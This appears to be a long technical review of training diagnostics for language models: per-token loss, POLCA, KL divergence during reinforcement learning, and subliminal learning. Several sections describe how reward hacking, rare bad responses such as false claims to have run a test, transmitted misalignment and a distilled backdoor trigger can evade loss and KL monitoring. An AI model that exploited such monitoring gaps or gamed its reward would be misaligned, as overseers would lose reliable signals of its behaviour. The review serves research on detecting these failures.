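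The grades are close together, though. The top-5 student's lead over the full-vocabulary student is statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher isn't. The test also favors a model that is good at ordinary words, because each model wrote its continuations by choosing among its 40 most probable tokens at every step. A reader of those stories can't tell how badly the model would predict an unusual word in someone else's text. Guo and colleagues accept that mean loss is still the right measure when rare words matter, and they recommend logging the median and the 95th percentile alongside it.

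### Sudden learning under a smooth curve

Percentiles can show that some tokens behave differently from others, but not what the model has learned about them. Research on that question goes back to the discovery of grokking. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could fit all their training examples, fail on held-out ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. Training loss can't be used to predict the change because it is already close to zero. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm one such network used for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They then measured how much of this algorithm the network had formed during training, and found that these measures improved gradually well before the held-out results jumped.

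Nanda and colleagues had to understand the algorithm before they could track it, but Kangaslahti and colleagues wanted to find such changes without knowing in advance what to look for. They start from the idea that a smooth loss curve may be the sum of many sudden drops. If a model learns a hundred skills at different times, and each cuts the loss on a few examples, the average declines steadily. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), undoes the averaging by following the loss on each token separately and splitting each change in that loss according to the direction in which the weights moved.

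A model's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves the point. POLCA collects the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, which are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At regular intervals during training, it computes the sharpest direction at right angles to those already collected and adds it to the list. It later drops directions along which the average loss rose over the run, since the weights were probably only oscillating there.

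For a token x and a direction b, the part of the loss change between two checkpoints that belongs to b is approximately

$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x)\big)\times\big(b\cdot\Delta\theta\big)$$

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the token's loss at the earlier checkpoint, and Δθ is the change in the weights. The left factor is therefore the slope of the token's loss along b, and the right factor is how far the weights moved along b. Suppose the slope is −3 nats per unit in one direction and +2 in another, and the weights move 0.05 units in both. The token's loss falls by 0.15 nats because of the movement in one direction and rises by 0.10 because of the other. An ordinary per-token curve would show only the net fall of 0.05. (POLCA also adds a correction for curvature, which made little difference in practice.)

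Adding up these contributions over training gives one curve per token per direction. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard the tokens whose curve rises and cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups curves of similar shape and sets outliers aside. Tokens whose loss drops at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill. Each direction is clustered separately, so one token can belong to several groups.

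### Carrying the one

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task whose required skills they already knew. They trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on the 5,000 digits in the answers to 1,250 held-out sums. To add 347 and 285, the model has to add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry a 1 into the tens column. Carrying is a separate skill, but the ordinary loss curves for digits that need a carry don't stand out from those for other digits.

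Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them quite well by position in the number, but not by whether they needed a carry. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51.4% of the digits needed one, compared with 97.3% when the digits were grouped using POLCA. Kangaslahti and colleagues then looked for hidden breakthroughs, meaning groups whose curves accelerate most sharply after step 1,000, when the overall loss has already flattened. Of the POLCA groups, 35.5% fit this description, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

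These results are a best case, because the researchers tuned the clustering on this same task and 97.3% is the figure for the best group from up to 50 directions. A set of random directions also produced a group with 90.2% carries, so finding the skill didn't require carefully chosen directions. The choice mattered more for timing, since only 3.1% of groups from random directions had hidden breakthroughs. A breakthrough here is a sharp change in one component of the loss, which movement along other directions can offset, so it doesn't prove that the model suddenly began to get more sums right.

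The second experiment used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. After filtering, 26 directions remained, and in 22 of them a simple grammatical description fitted at least one group. One group contained places where the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's opening clause. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", moved in the opposite direction to similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, so averaging the two would have cancelled part of the change.

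It is harder to say whether the groups found in English text are real skills, because there is no known skill to check them against, as there is with carrying in arithmetic. The researchers labelled the groups by parts of speech, then refined the labels by hand after reading typical examples, which favours grammar over knowledge or reasoning. POLCA also needs frequent checkpoints and computationally heavy calculations of curvature, and the researchers have not yet shown that it scales beyond small models. Its results are good evidence that a model can keep learning while its loss curve is flat, but the method is not yet practical for monitoring a large training run.

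### An 8-billion-parameter run that looked healthy

Loss can also hide a decline in abilities the model already had. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Steerling-8B at the company Guide Labs. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden tokens in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It also has a concept module, a layer that represents part of each prediction as a combination of labelled concepts that users can inspect and adjust.

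Madsen and colleagues pretrained a model on 1.2 trillion tokens. Validation loss fell quickly in the first half of the run, then levelled off and stayed stable. They also ran five benchmarks every 50 billion tokens. Scores on three of them held near their peaks, but scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, began to fall around the midpoint. The MMLU score eventually dropped about a quarter below its peak. The team saw the decline during the run, expected some recovery and continued to the end.

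The team later traced the run's problems to four causes, one of which was the masking schedule. Over the run, the typical share of hidden tokens rose from 20% to 80%, and the two benchmarks began to fall when it reached about 50%. With most of a text hidden, the model has little context to learn from. The team had chosen this schedule because it gave a slightly lower validation loss in trials with a smaller model, the same metric that later failed to reveal the problem.

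A short experiment supports this explanation for MMLU. Starting from the finished model, which scored 29.8%, the team trained one copy for 10 billion tokens with evenly distributed masking and another with masking around 80%. MMLU rose to 41.6% in the first copy and fell to 28.0% in the second. But on WinoGrande, both copies improved from 59.6% to 62.8%. Heavy masking may have caused the earlier drop in that score, but this experiment provides no evidence that it did.

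Another cause was the training data, which contained only a little over 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code. The team discovered the weakness at the end because the benchmarks it ran during training covered neither subject. The remaining two causes concerned the concept module. Late in training, the part that handles labelled concepts and the part that handles everything else began to store overlapping information, just as masking became heavy and the model had to rely more on its own predictions of which concepts were present. A separate metric for this overlap rose sharply in the final third of the run. The model also responded poorly when the team tried to steer its writing toward a concept, because its training had never included such steering.

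The team then trained for another 150 billion tokens with even masking, more mathematics and code, a revised penalty on overlap and short phases of steering practice. MMLU rose to 46.4%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. Because the team made all these changes at once, the recovery doesn't show how much each one contributed. The team also didn't do a second full-length run with even masking, so nobody knows whether its loss curve would have looked different.

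### When loss predicts test scores

Mean loss can still be a good measure of overall progress. In Guo and colleagues' story experiment, its correlation with the grades was −0.98, as good as the median's, across 18 checkpoints that were trained without distillation and differed only in size, learning rate and length of training. Among the 15 checkpoints of the distillation experiment, including the teacher's, the correlation was −0.22 for mean loss and −0.94 for the median. Mean and median agreed on which of two checkpoints was better in 96% of pairs without distillation and 51% with it. Developers can compute this agreement before running any other test. If it is low, the choice of average will affect which model looks best.

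In larger comparisons, too, loss is informative when models learn in similar ways. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained once on fresh text and others on repeated or paraphrased text. The models' average scores on five benchmarks all fell on one curve when plotted against validation loss. For harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, where models this small score close to zero, the paper used the loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy, and it is less surprising that one loss predicts another. *InfoLaw* (2026) also found a nearly straight-line relation between scores and loss, but it measured loss on the benchmarks themselves, not on general text.

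Loss is less reliable for choosing between models that are close together. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a baseline with seven models trained on altered copies of the same text. All seven had lower loss and a higher average score than the baseline, but their order by loss didn't exactly match their order by score.

Developers can also predict scores from the amount of computation without using loss at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted a simple formula to each of 12 benchmarks:

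$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. C is the computation used in training, and A and α are constants fitted to the benchmark. The formula applies to models trained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, here 20. When fitted to smaller runs and used to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger, it had an average error of 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. Various measures of loss also tracked accuracy closely, with R² above 0.95. But predicting loss from computation and then accuracy from loss gave about three times the error of the direct formula, because errors in the two steps compounded.

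Krajewski and colleagues say this works only when the mixture of training data stays the same. When they switched to a general web dataset, scores on general questions still rose predictably with computation, but scores on mathematics and code stayed near chance. Each benchmark also has a minimum scale below which predictions are unreliable, and the fits cover only pretraining, not the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Even within these limits, a smooth benchmark average can hide individual questions on which larger models do worse.

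The Apple results leave open whether averaging loses information that could improve the forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) tested this by training a small network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks from the first fifth of the model's training run. One version received the model's past scores and the probability it gave to each of 256,000 validation tokens. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve to mean loss, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

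Two other versions of the network isolate the effect of averaging. One received past scores and the average probability across validation tokens, and the other received only past scores. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, the version with the average did worse than the version with only past scores. The version with separate token probabilities beat both on all ten. Using these probabilities requires almost no extra computation, because training software already computes a loss for every token before it takes the mean.

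## What distance from the starting model predicts

Computing KL to the starting model requires neither test questions nor a grader, so developers often use it as a general warning signal during reinforcement learning. Von Csefalvay calls it perhaps the most important diagnostic for such runs, in a guide whose monitoring script prints a warning when KL passes 0.5 nats. A fixed threshold is useful only if the same KL corresponds to roughly the same amount of harm across runs.

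### When a higher reward stops helping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how KL relates to over-optimisation, in which further training keeps raising a reward model's score but lowers the quality the score is supposed to measure. Human judges would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

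They compared two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so the weights never change. The other way was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of KL and the starting model's gold score is set to zero, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

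The constants α and β differ by method and proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2 (a KL of 4 nats) and returns to zero when d = 4 (16 nats). Whatever the constants, the best-of-n score returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak. In the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

The proxy score and KL both kept rising after the gold score peaked. A developer who logged only those two curves would have seen no change in either when the answers began to get worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the proxy's errors on text unlike its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

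Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. With larger proxies, β was smaller, so the decline was gentler. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. For a single method and proxy, KL was therefore a good guide to where the gold score would start to fall, once someone had measured the gold score to find the peak.

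### Equal KL without equal harm

The relation did not hold across methods. The KL of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly because the starting model wrote every answer that the method keeps. Reinforcement learning changes the weights at each step, building on the previous step's changes. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning peaked at a much higher KL than best-of-n did, and declined more slowly afterwards as KL increased.

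Some of this extra movement is unrelated to the reward. A change in style can raise KL without affecting either reward model's score. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. A KL limit based on best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning much too early.

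Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not change the gold score at a given KL, whatever the penalty's weight, so the penalty acted much like stopping the run early. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence for the logarithm is weaker than the evidence for the overall shape. *Revisiting scaling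 laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. Developers with a new reward model still have to measure quality to find the KL beyond which it falls.

### KL on the new task and forgetting of old ones

The best evidence for KL as a warning signal concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they trained some copies by GRPO, with a reward for success and no KL penalty, and fine-tuned others on example answers, which stronger models had written for mathematics and chemistry. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding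 test. The GRPO models improved on the new task and lost almost nothing on the old ones, while the fine-tuned models forgot more as they improved.

KL explained much of this difference, even though Shenfeld and colleagues measured it only on prompts from the new task. They used $D_{KL}(\text{start}\,\|\,\text{trained})$, which weights differences by the starting model's probabilities. Gao and colleagues used the opposite direction, as do most reinforcement learning penalties. A quadratic curve in KL accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise, partly because the fit's errors average zero, but this is weak support because the same is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term.

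They also built a small version of the problem that they could run about 500 times per method. A simple network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many ways to be right. They tested how well different measures of change predicted how much worse the network became at recognising clothing.

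| What changed | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL, weighted by the starting model | 0.96 |
| KL, weighted by the trained model | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Network weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

They then changed the KL deliberately. They computed the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the starting model and fine-tuned the network on it. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that fine-tuning need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if the target answers are close to what the starting model would have produced.

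An example helps explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by method A 30% of the time, and correctly by method B 10% of the time. In the ideal case, rewarding correct answers removes the wrong ones and keeps A and B in the same proportion, so the trained model uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. The KL from the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers, is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Fine-tuning only on method B answers would also make the model always right, but with a KL of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a simplified form of reinforcement learning reaches the closest correct solution, but the proof's assumptions do not hold in general for neural networks.

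### Later tests of the forgetting result

Some later results agree. *GFT* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found the largest KL and the most forgetting after ordinary fine-tuning, and little of either after GRPO. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that fine-tuning forgets more than reinforcement learning. In its simplified mathematical model, however, fine-tuning could forget less when the starting distribution had a single peak.

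Other studies found that higher KL did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught new facts to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, forgetting rose moderately with KL. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation comes from only six training runs, so the negative ones could easily be due to chance. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skill than a fine-tuned one, even though its KL was larger.

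*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move toward the ones that score well. Old-task scores fell as KL rose under evolution strategies, but stayed stable over a wider range of KL under GRPO. This contradicts Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that one curve fits every training method. It also resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that, for over-optimisation, KL was informative within a method but not between methods.

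Part of the difficulty is that the convenient KL comes from the wrong prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves a guarantee for KL measured on the old tasks themselves. If a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, then

$$|\text{change in mean score}|\le \text{average of }\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{start})}$$

If the KL is 0.02 nats per response on every old-task prompt, the mean score on the old task can change by at most 20 percentage points. KL on the new task gives no such limit, because a model can stay close to its starting point on chemistry questions while its behaviour on coding problems changes completely. How useful new-task KL is depends on whether behaviour on the two tasks changes together, which researchers have to check by experiment. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) treats this relation as an assumption and limits it to models that do equally well on the new task.

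### A rare response that becomes common

Forgetting affects many answers at once, which makes it a favourable case for an average. Suppose instead that a model behaves exactly as before, except that a response type that used to appear once in a million responses now appears once in a hundred. It could be an insult or a false claim to have run a test. Let q be the old probability and a the new one. Then

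$$D_{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{start})=a\log\frac{a}{q}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

With q = 0.000001 and a = 0.01, the first term is 0.01 × log(10,000), or 0.0921 nats. The second is about −0.0099, because every other response has become slightly less likely. The total is 0.082 nats per response, or 0.00016 nats per token if responses are 500 tokens long.

A service that handles a million requests a day would go from one such response a day to 10,000, yet KL would be only about 0.08 nats, a sixth of the 0.5 at which von Csefalvay's script prints a warning. Generating two answers and keeping the better one (best-of-n with n = 2) gives a KL of 0.19 nats, more than twice as much. So a harmless improvement can have a larger KL than a serious new fault.

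The KL that best predicted forgetting is even less sensitive to this change. It is weighted by the starting model's probabilities, so it mostly measures what the model has stopped doing and gives little weight to new behavior. Here it is only 0.010 nats, and it would be almost the same if the bad response had previously appeared once in a trillion responses.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In theory, even a tiny KL can allow unlimited reward hacking. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the grader's reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. They distinguish light-tailed rewards from heavy-tailed ones, for which the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, so extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so.

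Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies when the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any reward, however high, and any KL above zero, however small, some model exceeds that reward on average while staying below that KL. If the heavy tail comes from the grader's errors and true value is light-tailed, the model's true value approaches a level no better than the starting model's as KL goes to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

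Suppose the starting model has probability 1/t³ of giving an answer with reward above t, and training raises that probability to 10/t. Those answers then add at least 10 to the average reward. At t = 1,000, their probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the KL from the starting model is 0.15 nats. At t = 1 million, it rises from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, and the KL is only 0.0003 nats, though the average still gains at least 10. If the starting probability had a light tail, such as $e^{-t}$, the KL would be about 10 nats in both cases.

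Only the reassuring half of the argument requires the errors to be independent of true value. If true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward errors probably aren't independent of true value, and suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline with reward models that may well have been light-tailed.

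The theorem also shows only that the bad models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think KL and reward would more likely both grow during training. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out the result. The researchers tested two open reward models, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test, on random token sequences, was ambiguous.

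They also searched for strings that would get extreme scores from one of these reward models. Llama 2, Meta's chat model, would have produced the best string with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. Writing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and produce a KL of 13.35 nats. That is more than 160 times the KL from making the once-in-a-million response equally frequent. A KL penalty is therefore much weaker against bad behaviour that the starting model already shows occasionally than against nonsense it would never write.

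### What a KL penalty can suppress

A stronger penalty would also restrain the bad behaviour, but it acts on every change, including the ones developers want. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) tested this in fine-tuning by adding a KL penalty at every token to the usual loss, in an attempt to limit overfitting to small sets of example conversations. Shi's doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), includes this work and reports the effect on standard language tasks and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges answers to open-ended requests.

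The penalty protected older abilities when the training data came from Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, raising the average score on the standard tasks from 45.54 to 49.31. With LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen conversations, it lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 2.58 to 0.06. The LIMA score was low to begin with, and a lighter penalty might have struck a better balance. But low KL in that run would have been a sign of failure, because the model had learned hardly any of what its developers wanted. The same trade-off matters when researchers use KL penalties to block traits inherited from a teacher or to keep a bad habit from spreading.

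### Estimating KL from samples

Everything so far assumes that developers know the KL. They can't add up every possible response, so training software estimates it from the responses the model happens to write. Three common estimators use the ratio r, which is the starting model's probability for a sampled response divided by the trained model's:

$$k_1=-\log r\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

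The table applies each one to whole responses in the once-in-a-million example, where the true KL is 0.082 nats.

| Estimator | Value for an ordinary response | Value for the bad response | Average over many responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | −0.010 | 9.21 | 0.082 |
| k₂ | 0.00005 | 42.4 | 0.424 |
| k₃ | 0.00005 | 8.21 | 0.082 |

On average, k₁ and k₃ are correct and k₂ is five times too high, but a single batch can be far from the average. A batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of not including the bad response. When it doesn't, the k₃ estimate is 0.00005, practically zero, and k₁ is negative, which a true KL can never be. If the bad response appears once, the k₃ estimate jumps to 0.13. On a dashboard, the k₃ curve looks like a nearly flat line with occasional spikes, which a developer might well smooth away as noise.

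An estimator can also give the right number and still push the model in the wrong direction. *KDRL* (2025) explains that k₃ is correct on average but its gradient, which determines how the model's parameters change, is not. For k₂, the gradient is correct on average but the value is not. In the example, the correct gradient pushes down the bad response with a weight of 9.21, the log of how many times more likely it has become. With k₃ in the loss, the weight is 1 − r, or just under 1, so the penalty would push the response down with about a ninth of the intended force, even though the logged KL was right on average.

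*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that popular implementations of GRPO put k₃ in the loss because its values vary less than those of k₁. Every arrangement the paper examines is biased when an older version of the model generated the rollouts. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that reinforcement learning for diffusion language models was unstable with k₃ and stable with k₂. That result may not carry over to ordinary language models, whose response probabilities are easier to calculate.

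*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers a partial remedy, an estimator that computes the exact KL over all possible next tokens at each position in a sampled text, instead of using only the token the model chose. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the standard sampling method. If the bad response begins with a distinctive word, the estimator includes that word's new 1% probability in every batch, even when no sampled response contains it, so the spikes disappear and the curve settles at 0.082.

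## Number sequences that pass on a teacher's preference

Even an exact KL divergence describes a model only on the prompts on which it is measured. In subliminal learning, a student model trained only on number sequences from its teacher picks up the teacher's preference for a particular animal. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. Other groups have repeated the experiment on several open models, but they disagree about how the effect works and what prevents it.

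### From owls to numbers and back

Researchers create the teacher by giving one copy of an ordinary chat model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, used a prompt that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." When asked to continue the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, a teacher with this prompt might write 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter discards replies that contain anything other than numbers in the requested format.

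The student starts from the same model but is never given the system prompt. It is fine-tuned on thousands of the remaining replies with the usual loss. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and count how often it names the teacher's favourite.

The rate depends heavily on how the student trains. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all the weights and 87% of the time when they trained a LoRA adapter of rank 1. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix, so rank 1 is the most restricted.

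A proper control is a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained such controls for five models and measured the probability that an answer began with the target animal, averaged over training. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probability rose by 9.1 percentage points for students of teachers with the preference and by 0.0 for controls. With Llama-3-8B, the increases were 0.8 points for those students and 0.0 for controls. The preference therefore comes from the teacher's system prompt rather than from training on numbers, though some models barely acquire it.

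An animal preference is harmless, but a more worrying variant uses a misaligned teacher, which gives harmful advice or expresses hostility to people. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that Cloud and colleagues found misaligned behaviour can also pass to a student. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably reproduce this result.

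Hu and colleagues did transmit misalignment by another method. They gave a small model a system prompt to be evil and used it to score 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They kept the 25,000 pairs whose preferred answers the prompt favoured most. All five models they trained on these pairs became more misaligned than they were before, and more misaligned than when trained on random pairs. The experiment selected ordinary text instead of generating numbers, so it doesn't settle whether numbers alone reliably transmit misalignment.

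### When teacher and student are different models

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen students named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, and the Llama students did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

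*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tests what a teacher and student must have in common for the preference to pass between them. It uses versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table shows how many students had a higher probability of naming the animal than every matched control.

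| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but the largest gain for a pair that shared neither property was 61.1 points. Shared initial weights therefore help a great deal but aren't necessary.

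### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step from the starting weights to improve on an objective $L_T$, such as a liking for owls, and this changes its weights by $\Delta_T$. The student starts from the same weights and takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs.

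Let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output for those inputs. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its step is

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the two steps together gives

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

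A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Because the teacher moved straight down the slope of $L_T$, the student's step can't increase $L_T$, whatever inputs the student trained on.

In a model with two weights, a and b, the teacher raises a by 0.01 and b by 0.02. The model's output on number prompts is a − b, so the teacher's output is 0.01 lower than the student's. To match it, the student lowers a by 0.005 and raises b by 0.005. This moves the student away from the teacher in a and towards it in b. The dot product of the two weight changes is 0.01 × (−0.005) + 0.02 × 0.005, or 0.00005, which is positive because b counts for more in the teacher's objective. If the teacher had raised both weights by the same amount, its output on numbers would not have changed, and the student would have learned nothing.

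The theorem thus rules out movement in the wrong direction but doesn't guarantee movement in the right one. Nobody could have predicted from it that a student would name cats 87% of the time. It also assumes that the student matches the teacher's full output scores. In the language model experiments, the student sees only sampled numbers that have been filtered. The proof doesn't cover the sampling, which adds noise, or the filtering, which changes the distribution that the student imitates. The theorem doesn't directly apply to a teacher with a system prompt either, because that teacher has the same weights as the student, so $\Delta_T$ is zero.

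Real training also takes many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result because the slopes in J change as the student trains. A teacher that has moved further from its starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

The best evidence about later steps comes from a toy experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student is never trained on digits, yet it learns to classify them. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the student's updates stayed weakly aligned throughout training with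 the direction that improves digit recognition, and that this alignment helps cause the student to learn the digits.

### Whether loss or KL gives the trait away

A training curve would be useful here if it differed between students of animal-loving teachers and students of ordinary ones. A search found no published loss or KL curves comparing the two, but several measurements are relevant.

Hu and colleagues measured how well untrained Qwen2.5-7B predicts the teacher's numbers under different system prompts, and how often each prompt made the model name the target animal. The table gives averages for four animals. All the prompts except the default and the teacher's own came from automatic searches for text that lowers the loss.

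| System prompt | Loss on the teacher's numbers | Names the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.516 | 5% |
| Gibberish from a search (GBDA) | 0.452 | 9% |
| Readable text from a search (LARGO) | 0.449 | 38% |
| Readable text from a search (SALVE) | 0.437 | 88% |
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% |

The loss is the entropy of the data plus the KL from the teacher. The loss is 0.106 nats higher under the default prompt than under the teacher's own prompt, so the KL at the start of training is 0.106 nats. For a control student, whose teacher is the starting model, that KL is zero. The two loss curves should differ in this set-up because the control student can only memorise individual sequences, while the other student also has something systematic to learn.

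But that difference wouldn't identify a trait. The gibberish prompt closes 60% of the gap with almost no effect on the preference, and prompts that raise the rate to 38% close another 0.003 nats. In ordinary distillation, the teacher is also a different and usually better model, so the student's loss can start high and fall for many legitimate reasons.

Students trained on the same data can also reach similar losses whether or not they acquire the teacher's preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained some students with plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for every weight, and others with Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately. Both groups reached similarly low training loss, but only the Adam students acquired the preference.

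Feng and colleagues found the same with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Their teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students trained with low-rank adapters learned the rule from number sequences, but students trained by updating all their weights did not, although their distillation loss was just as low.

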